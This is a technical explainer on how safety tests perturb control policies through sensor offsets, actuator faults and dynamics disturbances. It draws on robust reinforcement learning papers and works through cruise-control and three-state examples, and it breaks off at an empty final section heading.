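# Sensor and actuator perturbation models for testing the safety of control policies

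## The control loop and the points where a test can perturb it

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for actuators, the motors, valves and other devices that act on the physical world. Aircraft autopilots and thermostats both run one. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and they use "controller" to mean the same thing as "policy". A policy may be a short formula tuned by hand or a neural network trained by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In either case, the sensor readings may be wrong and the actuators may not carry out commands exactly.

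A perturbation model mathematically describes the errors a safety test introduces, where they enter the system, and how large they may be. The tester runs the policy under those errors, typically in simulation, and checks whether the plant reaches a dangerous condition. The errors can falsify the policy's inputs, change the effect of its commands, or disturb the plant directly. These tests find different faults because of the structure of the control loop.

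### One loop, three equations

Cruise control in a car has all the parts of a control loop. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes its job as holding a constant velocity despite disturbances, which come mainly from changes in the slope of the road. The controller measures the speed and adjusts the throttle, which changes the speed and therefore the next measurement, forming a feedback loop. A common design computes the throttle from a term proportional to the current gap between desired and measured speed and an integral term proportional to the sum of past gaps.

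Three equations describe one step of any such loop:

y = h(x) + δ

u = sat(π(y) + η)

x′ = f(x, u, w)

The state x is the true physical condition of the plant, which for the car is its true speed. The function h gives the reading that perfect sensors would produce. The observation offset δ is an error added to that reading before the policy uses it, so the policy receives y while the true state stays the same.

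In the second equation, π is the policy and η is the actuator perturbation, a change to the command between the policy and the plant. The function sat (saturation) limits the command to what the actuator can deliver. If the throttle runs from 0 to 1 and the policy commands 0.9, a perturbation of +0.2 adds only 0.1, because the throttle cannot open further.

The third equation gives the state one step later, x′. The symbol w stands for everything else that changes how the plant moves, such as a headwind, a hill or extra passengers. The notation π(y) is shorthand, since a policy with an integral term also uses past readings.

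If the driver sets 30 m/s and the speedometer reads 2 m/s too high, the integral term keeps changing the throttle until the reading is 30. The car settles at a true 28 m/s, and nothing in the loop corrects the error. If instead the throttle always opens a little less than the policy commands, the car slows, the reading drops, and the integral term raises the command until the speed is back at 30. The loop corrects for a hill in the same way, provided the throttle has range left.

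Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, give the general result that a controller with integral action has no steady-state error, though the loop may oscillate and never reach a steady state. They also plot a speed controller's response to a step from 25 to 30 m/s for cars of 1,000 to 3,000 kg, and every car reaches 30 m/s within about 5 seconds. The integral term that compensates for a hill, a weak throttle or a tripled mass therefore also holds the car at the wrong speed when the speedometer is off.

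Control engineers drew these distinctions long before neural networks were trained to drive. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, lists load disturbances, measurement noise and process variations as separate concerns.

### Decision processes, return and safety violations

Researchers who study learned policies model the same loop as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions (the commands), a reward for each step, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. If the policy receives only an observation of the state, the model is a partially observed Markov decision process, which adds an observation function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The observation function corresponds to the first loop equation, and the transition function corresponds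 to the third.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as a requirement that some bad event never occurs over the whole sequence of states, and a failure as any violation of that property. A single run that breaks the property is enough to prove a violation. In the survey's aviation example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

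Many simulators express such properties as constraints. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a test suite with a cart-mounted pole and simple quadrotors, requires c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step for each constraint function c. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which the system must always satisfy, from probabilistic ones and from soft ones, which the designer only encourages the system to satisfy. A single counterexample is enough to show failure only for a hard constraint; for a probabilistic one, the tester has to know how often violations happen.

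A policy can earn a low return without violating a safety constraint, even in the cruise-control example. Let the reward per step be −(speed − 30)², and let the safety constraint cap the speed at 33 m/s. The car settles at 26 m/s if the speedometer reads 4 m/s high, and at 34 m/s if it reads 4 m/s low. Either offset reduces the reward by 16 per step once the car has settled, so a search for the lowest return would rank the two about equally, although only the second breaks the cap. The tester must also evaluate the constraint on the true speed, because the speedometer settles at 30 m/s in both cases and a check on the readings alone would pass the unsafe run.

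### Five elements to perturb, two parts of the model to alter

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by the point at which they enter the loop. It uses "perturb" for modifying one item within a single step, such as an observation or an action, and "alter" for changing a component of the decision process itself. An attack can perturb any of five elements or alter either of two components. In the table, f₀ stands for the undisturbed dynamics.

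| Element perturbed | When the change happens | In the loop equations | Component altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Before the policy decides | δ | Observation function |
| Action | After the policy decides, before the command takes effect | η | Transition function |
| Current state | After the policy decides, before the plant responds | x′ = f₀(x + w, u) | Transition function |
| Transition | While the plant responds | f₀ itself changes, for instance through a different mass | Transition function |
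| Next state | After the plant responds, before the next decision | x′ = f₀(x, u) + w | Transition function |

An actuator attack is one kind of dynamics attack because it changes the transition function from the policy's commands to the next state. Substituting the second loop equation into the third shows that when the policy issues the command a, the plant moves to f(x, sat(a + η), w), so the same command in the same state now has a different result. Schott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that is commanded to steer at an angle α but steers at α + ε.

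Schott and colleagues note that perturbing actions limits the variety of dynamics a test can produce. For example, a throttle error can change a car's speed, but it cannot push the car sideways as a crosswind can.

An observation offset affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision. For example, Åström and Murray's proportional controller opens the throttle fully once the speed gap exceeds a threshold, and beyond that point a small error in the speed reading doesn't change the throttle. A perturbation of the dynamics acts directly on the next state, so Schott and colleagues treat even a single one as affecting the entire rest of the run.

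The two state perturbations differ in whether the policy can observe the change before its next command takes effect. If a gust shifts a drone after the policy has computed a command but before the motors respond, the command is based on a position the drone has already left. If the gust arrives after the motors respond, the next sensor reading includes the shift, and the policy can react to it immediately.

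Convenience probably influences which of these tests people run. Schott and colleagues point out that perturbing an observation or an action means editing a vector, which works in any simulator, while the other three require changes to the simulator itself. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most studied attacks on learned policies and attributes this interest to neural networks' known sensitivity to small input changes.

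### Two traps of vocabulary

"State perturbation" often means a false reading of the state. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker sees the true state and produces a perturbed version. The policy receives only the perturbed version, while the plant evolves from the true state. The state-adversarial decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) has the same structure. Yuan and colleagues also list "state" among the disturbances their suite supports, and they describe state disturbances as applying to observations of the state.

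In Schott and colleagues' taxonomy, by contrast, a state perturbation changes the plant's actual state. Confusing the two meanings can mislead anyone who relies on a test result. For example, a drone policy that tolerates "state perturbations" of 0.1 m may never have been tested with the drone physically displaced by 0.1 m. A reader can tell which meaning applies by checking whether the simulator computes the next state from the perturbed state or the original one.

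Papers use the word "dynamics" just as inconsistently. Schott and colleagues include actuator perturbations in the term. Yuan and colleagues use "dynamics disturbances" for outside forces such as wind, and they list disturbances to the command separately. *Fuz-RL* (2026) tests observation, action and dynamics uncertainty as three settings, so its use of the term also excludes actuator perturbations.

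*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, does not use "dynamics" as a top-level category and instead groups disruptors into observation, action and environment. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) adopts that split for 102 simulated control tasks. It classifies a sudden kick to the plant's velocity as an environment disruption, although the kick directly changes the plant's state. A broad definition of "dynamics perturbation" is more useful for comparing tests of sensors with tests of everything downstream of the policy. Under that definition, a dynamics perturbation is any change to how the plant moves, whether it comes through the actuators, from an outside force or from an altered physical parameter.

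### Noise, faults and adversaries

A test also needs a rule for choosing the value of δ, η or w at each step. With random noise, the test draws the value from a probability distribution, regardless of what the policy is doing. Gu and colleagues provide Gaussian and uniform distributions as defaults.

A fault is a component that has stopped working as designed, such as a speed sensor with a constant bias or a throttle that sticks. It tends to persist, and nobody chose its value to do harm. Yuan and colleagues let testers apply white noise, a step or an impulse to readings and commands. The step is most like a fault because the error continues once it starts.

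An adversary is a procedure that picks the perturbation that harms the policy most from the set the test allows. That set is the perturbation bound, and testers often state it as a maximum size per channel. An adversary may represent a real attacker. For example, *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers malicious code in the software that processes camera images and in the actuator that executes a command. A safety test can also use an adversary when no attack is expected, and Corso and colleagues base their whole account of safety validation on one.

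Part of the reason is that random testing can take too many runs, whereas an adversary concentrates its runs near the dangerous cases. Corso and colleagues observe that random search becomes inefficient, or even intractable, when failures are rare, and *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* finds the search for failures especially hard against a well-trained controller. If a policy fails in one random run out of a million, a tester needs about three million runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Yuan and colleagues report that one instance of their simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so three million ten-second runs would take between 17 and 35 days.

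Random noise also almost never produces a constant bias, which ordinary faults easily cause. If a sensor error has a fixed size and a random sign at each step, the chance that it keeps one chosen sign for 100 steps is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. A miscalibrated sensor keeps the same sign at every step. An adversary can choose a constant bias of that size if the bound allows it. A policy that survives the worst perturbation within the bound therefore survives every fault within the bound, provided the search found the worst one.

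The adversary can also represent the part of the plant's dynamics that the designer does not know. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treats safety as a game between the controller and an adversarial disturbance that represents these unknown dynamics. The disturbance bound has to be wide enough to capture them with confidence, but it should be as tight as possible, since a wider bound shrinks the set of states that the controller can guarantee to keep safe.

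The worst-case perturbation may be unrealistic. Schott and colleagues warn that a very large set of allowed perturbations forces a policy to prepare for highly unrealistic scenarios, and that in the extreme, training against such a set yields a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. Corso and colleagues attach a probability to each sequence of disturbances, so the tester can check whether a failure exists, find the most likely one, or estimate how often failures occur. Without such probabilities, an adversarial failure shows only that some perturbation within the bound makes the policy fail. Its practical importance depends on whether real sensors, actuators and winds can produce errors of that size.

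## Offsets added to sensor readings

As the loop equations showed, an observation offset can do harm only by changing the policy's commands. For example, a drone should hover at 2.5 m but is at 2 m. Its altimeter reads 1 m too high, so the policy receives 3 m and commands a descent. That command would be right at 3 m, but here it moves the drone further below its target height.

### The state-adversarial decision process

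*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* turns this step into a mathematical model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It takes an ordinary decision process and adds a perturbation set B(s) for every true state s. B(s) contains all the readings that the adversary may show the policy while the plant is in s. (Work on decision processes writes s for the state that the loop equations call x, and this model assumes that a perfect sensor would show s itself.) One step runs as follows:

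1. The plant is in state s. The adversary, which knows s, picks a reading ŝ from B(s).
2. The policy receives ŝ and chooses the command a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The plant moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the policy earns the reward R(s, a, s′).

B(s) usually contains readings close to s, such as all those within the sensor's known error. A common choice is every reading that differs from the true one by at most ε in each channel. A partially observed decision process cannot represent this adversary, because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, whereas the adversary chooses the reading based on the policy under test.

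### The worst offsets against a finished policy

A tester with a finished policy wants to know, for each state s, the return V(s) that the policy still earns from there under the most harmful readings allowed. Picking the reading that costs the most reward right now does not give the answer, since it may leave the plant in a better position later. The Bellman operator L therefore weighs the present reward and the future together:

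(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each candidate reading ŝ, the sums give the policy's expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the plant's next state. The minimum selects the reading with the lowest total. The tester starts with V = 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the operator to every state until the values stop changing.

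This procedure converges to the true worst-case values from any starting guess (Theorem 2 of the paper). Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 690 sweeps are enough to reduce it to a thousandth of its initial size.

A supporting lemma shows that once the policy is fixed, the policy and the plant together form an ordinary decision process for the adversary. The adversary's action is the reading it shows, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. An ordinary decision process with finitely many states always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a worst adversary always exists, and the same one is worst from every starting state. An adversary with a memory or a clock can do no more harm than one that looks only at the current state.

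These results assume that the policy has no memory. A cruise controller with an integral term meets this assumption if the tester counts the accumulated sum as part of the state. The sweeps are also practical only when the number of states is manageable, so for most real plants the tester has to approximate the worst adversary by search instead.

The lowest return is not always the most dangerous outcome, as the two speedometer errors in the cruise-control example showed. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) extends the lemma from reward to safety cost, showing that a deterministic adversary can maximise the accumulated cost against a fixed policy. A tester can therefore assign a cost of 1 to each step that breaks a constraint and run the same calculation with a maximum instead of a minimum.

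Sensor offsets can also cause failures in policies that don't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exactly optimal path through a small grid that contained a target and several traps. They then let an adversary shift the observed position by one cell up, down, left or right. Under the worst shifts, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap. The policy was a lookup table with no approximation error, so its weakness came from relying on an exact position. A classical controller can have the same weakness, so it needs the same test.

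### A three-state example

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* works through a toy plant with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two commands. The printed transition table conflicts with the values derived from it, but those values fit a rule in which one command keeps the plant in its current state and the other moves it from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ or from S₃ to S₁. The policy earns 1 for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show the policy any of the three states at any time.

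| Policy | Return without offsets, from S₁ / S₂ / S₃ | Return under the worst offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 / 66 / 63 | 61 / 66 / 63 |

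The first policy is the best one without offsets, but it loses all its reward with them. When the plant is in S₁, the adversary shows S₂, so the policy stays in S₁ and gets no reward. When the plant is in S₂ or S₃, the adversary shows S₁, so the policy moves on and gets no reward. The other four policies lose nothing because their behavior doesn't depend on the sensor reading.

The best policy may have to be random (Theorem 3), and the toy plant proves this by example. Of its eight deterministic policies, six use both commands. The adversary can always show these six a reading that triggers the wrong command, so they earn 0. The other two are "always stay" and "always move", and neither reaches 50 from every state, whereas the coin flip does.

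Under Theorem 4, there may be no policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, a policy must choose to stay for every reading the adversary could show there, including S₁, so it earns nothing when the plant is actually in S₁. If the weighted coin in the last row stays with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the return starting in S₂ rises to about 85, but the return starting in S₁ falls to about 43.

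The theorem covers only policies without memory, and its proof did not show whether memory would help. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved that no policy with memory is best from every state of the same toy plant either. They also proved that a best policy exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. "Always stay" earns the maximum of 100 if the toy plant always starts in S₂, but it earns 0, less than the coin flip, if the plant always starts in S₁.

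### Results that matter for training

Someone testing a finished policy needs Theorem 2 and its lemma. Theorems 3 and 4 are about finding a good policy. They matter to the tester only because they imply that a poor result under the worst offsets does not prove that another policy would have done better.

Theorem 5 looks more useful for testing than it is. It bounds the return that the worst offsets can take away:

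largest loss over all states ≤ α × largest D between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), for any s and any ŝ in B(s)

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest |R|

D is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two readings lead to the same action probabilities and 1 when they never lead to the same action. A policy whose behaviour hardly changes within B(s) therefore cannot lose much reward.

The bound is loose because α is large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although a policy can lose at most 100. The bound is below this maximum only if offsets change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy that picks from a list of commands, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is either zero or about two hundred times the largest possible loss.

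It is mainly useful in training, where it justifies penalizing any change in the action distribution within B(s), and the paper's policies are trained that way. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training variant that allows only offsets that cannot change the optimal action. Safety testers cannot accept this restriction, because it excludes the offsets that make braking look unnecessary when it is necessary.

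Memory can also help in training. Against one fixed adversary, the policy faces an ordinary partially observed process, in which past readings carry information about the true state. Zhang and colleagues solved their grid this way and obtained a controller with eight memory states, which earned close to the full reward against the adversary that had defeated the lookup table. But that adversary was the worst one for the lookup table, so a tester would have to compute a new one for the controller.

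### How offsets behave over time

The decision process limits each reading separately, so the adversary can move the reading from one edge of B(s) to the other between steps. Real sensor faults usually follow a pattern. The table applies six such faults to a car whose cruise control is set to 30 m/s.

| Pattern | Reading | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | True speed plus a fixed b | It settles at 30 − b |
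| Drift | True speed plus an error that changes slightly at each step | Its true speed gradually moves away from 30 |
| Independent error | True speed plus a new random error at each step | The throttle jitters, but the average speed stays near 30 |
| Frozen reading | The last value before the fault | If the reading froze at 29, the integral term opens the throttle to its limit |
| Replayed reading | A recording of earlier readings | If the recording shows steady cruising, the throttle never responds to a hill |
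| Missing reading | Whatever the software substitutes | If it substitutes 0, the throttle opens fully |

For the last three patterns, the offset is the gap between the reading and a true speed that keeps changing, so it has no natural maximum. A test that caps the offset at 2 m/s will miss most of the offsets that a frozen or missing reading can produce. The tester can cover missing readings by adding 0 to B(s), which is a set and need not be a small interval around the true value. Frozen readings are harder to cover because the tester has to include the last good value in the state.

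The names for these offsets vary between papers. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tests a satellite controller with gyroscope noise, a bias that is constant within each run, and a drift that starts at zero and changes randomly at each step. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset. It also includes attenuation, which multiplies the signal by a factor between 0 and 1, so the error grows with the true value.

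Some tests limit the whole sequence of offsets instead of each one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) requires the combined size of all offsets in a run to stay within ε. If that size is the square root of the sum of squares and ε is 1, the adversary can add a single offset of 1 or a constant bias of 0.1 for 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the largest constant bias falls to 0.01. This limit suits brief glitches, but it is a poor model of a miscalibrated sensor, because the sensor's bias does not shrink as the run gets longer.

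A constant bias can be enough to make a policy fail. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran a trained walking policy on a simulated four-legged robot and shifted the gyroscope's turning-rate reading up or down by a constant 0.3 rad/s. The robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 runs. Across 640 runs with a range of sensor faults, it completed 373 without falling but followed its speed command in only 259 of those. A tester who counted only falls would therefore miss the 114 runs in which the robot stayed up but failed at its task.

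Studies differ on how much missing readings harm a controller. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tests a robot policy that acts on camera images. Blank frames in two of every seven queries cut the success rate on one task from 1.00 to 0.510, while stale frames, blur and a frozen camera each lowered it by at most 0.08. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), intermittent loss of the camera signal hardly affected drone controllers, learned or classical. Visual noise did the most damage, reducing reward by 25 to 27 percent for the learned policies and 37 to 39 percent for the classical ones. The difference between the studies may be partly due to what the software substitutes for a lost frame. A stale frame still resembles the current scene, but a blank one, which some camera drivers produce when they time out, is unlike anything the policy receives in normal use. A test report is therefore much more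 useful if it specifies what replaced the lost frames instead of mentioning only "dropout".

### Before or after the state estimator

Many controllers act on an estimate of the state, which a state estimator computes by combining raw readings, often over many steps and with a model of the plant. The offset in the state-adversarial process can represent an error in either the measurement or the estimate, and the two errors can differ greatly in size.

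Suppose an estimator smooths the speed by adding 90 percent of its last estimate to 10 percent of the new reading. A single error of 2 m/s in a reading shifts the estimate by only 0.2 m/s, and an error that alternates between +2 and −2 m/s leaves the estimate off by about 0.1 m/s. But a constant bias of 2 m/s puts the estimate off by 1.3 m/s after ten steps and eventually by the full 2 m/s.

Other estimators amplify errors. If the software computes speed from the difference between successive positions, 50 times a second, a position error that alternates between +1 cm and −1 cm produces a speed error of 1 m/s, while a constant error of 1 cm produces none. The most harmful pattern for one estimator can therefore be harmless for another, and a tester who adds offsets after the estimator won't find out which patterns it passes on to the policy.

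Offsets added after the estimator are useful because they test the policy on its own and cover mistakes that the estimator makes when every sensor works. But the adversary may combine a false position with a false speed in a way that no sensor fault could produce.

Checks between the sensors and the policy can catch a large spike but miss a slow drift. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) includes a building controller that rejects a reading if it is outside 380 to 5,000 parts per million or differs from the last valid reading by more than 800. If no estimate is available, the controller switches to a rule based on how many people are present. A drift of 10 parts per million per reading passes both checks, even though the sensor is off by 500 after 50 readings.

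Repair software can go further and reconstruct the reading. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) put a detector and a denoiser in front of an unchanged policy. During training, they treated the denoiser and the policy as one network and computed attacks against the combination. A tester should also attack the combination, since the denoiser may easily remove the offset that is worst for the bare policy.

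Fault detection should be tested separately from repair. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that reconstructing traffic readings before they reach a signal controller cuts average travel time by 12.75 percent when sensors fail. They assume that a separate monitor has already flagged the bad readings, so the figure does not cover faults that the monitor would miss. On Ziegler and colleagues' walking robot, repair raised the number of successful runs from 259 to 429 out of 640 when the software could diagnose the fault from earlier runs, and to 382 when it had to detect the fault while the robot was walking. In the second case, repair triggered in only 454 of the 640 faulty runs, and never before 5.48 seconds. Even when the researchers told the software which sensor was faulty, 189 runs failed. They had also chosen some of the faults after seeing how well an early version of the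 software diagnosed them, which may make the repair look more effective than it is.

### Faults that an offset cannot reproduce

Tests with sensor offsets show whether wrong readings lead a policy to issue unsafe commands. They cannot show what happens when the brakes deliver half the requested force or the road is icier than the designer assumed, because every command still has its normal effect on the plant. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on actuation hardware from their study.

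This gap matters because a policy can become immune to offsets by ignoring its sensors. False readings do not worsen the performance of the coin flip in the three-state example. Similarly, speedometer errors cannot change the behaviour of a car with a fixed throttle, but the car will slow down when it climbs a hill.

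## Changes to the commands that reach the actuators

An actuator perturbation leaves the sensor readings accurate, so the policy observes the real result at the next step and can correct it. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained policy tends to counteract each actuator perturbation one step later, but does not counteract an attack on its sensor readings in this way.

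When an actuator delivers only part of each command, the policy loses authority, the range of effects its commands can have on the plant. Suppose a car needs a throttle of 0.4 to hold 30 m/s on a flat road and 0.7 on a hill, but the throttle delivers only 60 percent of each command. On the flat road, the policy's integral term raises the command to 0.67 and the speed returns to 30 m/s. On the hill, even a full command of 1.0 delivers only 0.6, so the car slows down although the policy receives the correct speed.

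Some policies rely on a state estimator, and many estimators predict the next state from the command that the policy issued. If the actuator does something else, the prediction is wrong, and the policy may act on a false estimate for a while even though every sensor works.

Policies can rank in one order under sensor offsets and in the opposite order under actuator perturbations. In this example, an adversary in the three-state plant described earlier has a 0.1 probability of replacing each command with its own. The table gives the returns when the plant starts in S₂ and γ is 0.99.

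| Policy | Undisturbed | Worst sensor offsets | Worst replaced commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Always stay | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 45 |

The first policy observes the true state, so it earns a reward of 1 whenever the adversary does not replace its command. "Always stay" ignores its readings, so it does not respond when the adversary moves the plant. After two replaced commands, the plant is in S₁, where the policy stays permanently and earns no reward.

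### Replacing a command or blending it

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of a disturbed command. In both, the policy issues the command a, an adversary issues ā, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's share of control.

- **Replacement:** the plant receives a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α.
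- **Blending:** the plant always receives (1 − α)a + αā.

Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with abrupt events, such as someone pushing a robot. They associate blending with a constant force or a robot that is heavier than expected.

Under replacement, the best policy never needs to be random. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the plant receives a in state s and the adversary keeps interfering afterwards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, show that the best achievable return satisfies

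V(s) = (1 − α) × max over a of Q(s, a) + α × min over b of Q(s, b)

Runs have a fixed length, so V and Q also depend on the step. Only one of the two commands reaches the plant, so the adversary's best choice at that step doesn't depend on the policy's choice. The policy can pick the command with the highest Q. To evaluate a finished policy, a tester replaces the maximum with the average of Q over the commands the policy would issue.

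The replacement model is a special case of a robust decision process, which evaluates a policy under the worst transition function and reward function in a given set. Each possible adversary defines one member of the set, a plant that executes the policy's command with probability 1 − α and the adversary's command otherwise. The tester therefore has to supply only α instead of a whole set of plant models. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification prevents the model from representing every kind of worst case.

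Under blending, the two commands combine into one, so the adversary's best choice depends on what the policy does. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may therefore need to be random. Their example has a single state, commands between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the command that the plant receives. If the policy always commands 1, the adversary chooses −1, and the reward is (1 − 2α)², or 0.64 when α = 0.1. No other deterministic policy earns more. If the policy instead picks 1 or −1 by a coin flip, the adversary cannot know which way to push, so its best choice is 0, and the reward is (1 − α)², or 0.81.

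A random policy loses this advantage if the adversary intercepts the command on its way to the motor, because the adversary can then always oppose it, which brings the reward back down to 0.64. A test report on a random policy should therefore specify whether the adversary saw the command or only the state. The distinction doesn't matter for a deterministic policy, because anyone who knows the policy and its input can work out the command.

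A simpler variant adds an error directly to the command. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), Nie, Fu and colleagues let the plant receive a + δ, where no component of δ may exceed ε in size. They prove that, for a fixed policy, repeatedly applying a worst-case Bellman operator converges to the true worst-case return, as it does for sensor offsets. The operator here takes the minimum over errors added to the command instead of over readings shown to the policy.

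### The 2019 robot simulations

Tessler and colleagues also trained neural-network policies against both kinds of adversary in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research. On a one-legged hopping robot, they tried α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, training each configuration from five random seeds. They evaluated the final policies over 100 episodes without an adversary, giving the robot masses not used in training.

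Training with replacement worked best when α was between 0.1 and 0.15. For blending, Tessler and colleagues found no clear relationship between α and performance. They then used an α of 0.1 for both methods on other simulated robots, where they also replaced some commands with random ones. Both methods outperformed an ordinary baseline on most of these robots, even without perturbation.

The exception was the inverted pendulum, a pole that the policy must keep balanced, where policies trained with replacement did worse than ordinary ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had tuned the settings on the hopping robot, or because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task at all. The second explanation is plausible because the pole needs constant correction, so a lost command does more harm than it would on a stable plant. If it is right, an α that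 is mild for one plant can be too strong for another.

These experiments show that training with disturbed commands can help a policy cope with a changed mass, but they don't measure how a policy performs under the worst disturbed commands. The convergence proof requires exact calculation, so it offers limited support for the neural-network version, which Tessler and colleagues call a heuristic.

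### What broken actuators do

Real actuators fail in more specific ways. Liu and colleagues say that noise, a limited power range and outright failure can disturb commands. The table lists six common forms of disturbance for a steering motor that accepts commands from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right).

| Fault | What the motor delivers | Largest error | Effect on a car keeping its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
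| Additive bias | a + b | The size of b | It drifts to one side until the policy holds an opposite command |
| Loss of effectiveness | ka, with a gain k between 0 and 1 | 1 − k | It turns less sharply than the policy commands |
| Stuck | A fixed value c | 1 plus the size of c | It follows one curve, whatever the policy does |
| Reversed | −a | 2 | Each correction steers it further from the lane |
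| Delay | An earlier command | 2 | Corrections come late, and the car may weave |
| Dead zone | 0 if a is smaller than z in size, otherwise a | z | It wanders until the policy commands more than z |

An additive test with ε = 0.3 covers a bias of up to 0.3, a dead zone of up to 0.3 and a 30 percent loss of effectiveness, because the adversary could choose those errors. It doesn't cover a motor that is stuck at full left or wired backwards. Blending with α = 0.3 reproduces the 30 percent loss if the adversary always chooses 0, but α must exceed 0.5 for the adversary to reverse a full-strength command.

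Replacement with a small α is a poor model of persistent perturbations. With α = 0.1, the chance that the adversary controls ten steps in a row is 1 in 10 billion. In a loop that runs 50 times a second, ten steps last a fifth of a second. A policy can therefore do well in this test and still crash when a motor sticks for one second.

Reversal is unusual because accurate feedback makes the error worse. If a car's steering commands are reversed, for example, the policy steers harder as the car gets further from its lane, and the motor turns the wheels further in the wrong direction.

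When commands are delayed, the plant's next state depends on commands that the policy issued earlier, so the tester has to add to the state any commands that have not yet taken effect. Even short delays matter at speed, since a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 m before a correction delayed by 0.2 seconds takes effect.

### Before or after saturation

The loop equations add the error before saturation. A tester could also add it after saturation, and this order can determine whether the perturbation has any effect.

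Suppose the policy's formula gives 1.5, the motor's limit is 1, and the error is −0.3. If the error is added before saturation, the sum is 1.2, which saturation cuts to 1, so the motor still delivers full power. If the error is added after saturation, the command is first cut to 1 and then reduced to 0.7. The order matters in the same way for loss of effectiveness. A gain of 0.7 applied before the limit turns 1.5 into 1.05, which still saturates at 1, while the same gain applied after the limit gives 0.7.

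Whether a perturbation should come before or after saturation depends on the fault it models. Corruption of the signal on its way to the motor should come before saturation, while the loss of force in a worn motor that can no longer produce its rated force should come after. If a tester models the worn motor with a gain before saturation, the gain may have no effect when the policy needs full power.

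An error added after saturation can push a command beyond what the motor can deliver. For example, an error of +0.3 on a command saturated at 1 gives 1.3. The tester can apply the limit a second time, or treat the excess as an outside force and justify its size separately.

Many learned policies can only output values within the actuator's range, so an error that moves the command inward has the same effect whether it is applied before or after clipping. The order matters more for controllers with an integral term, because the accumulated sum can push the calculated command far beyond the limit.

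### Policies that command the limits

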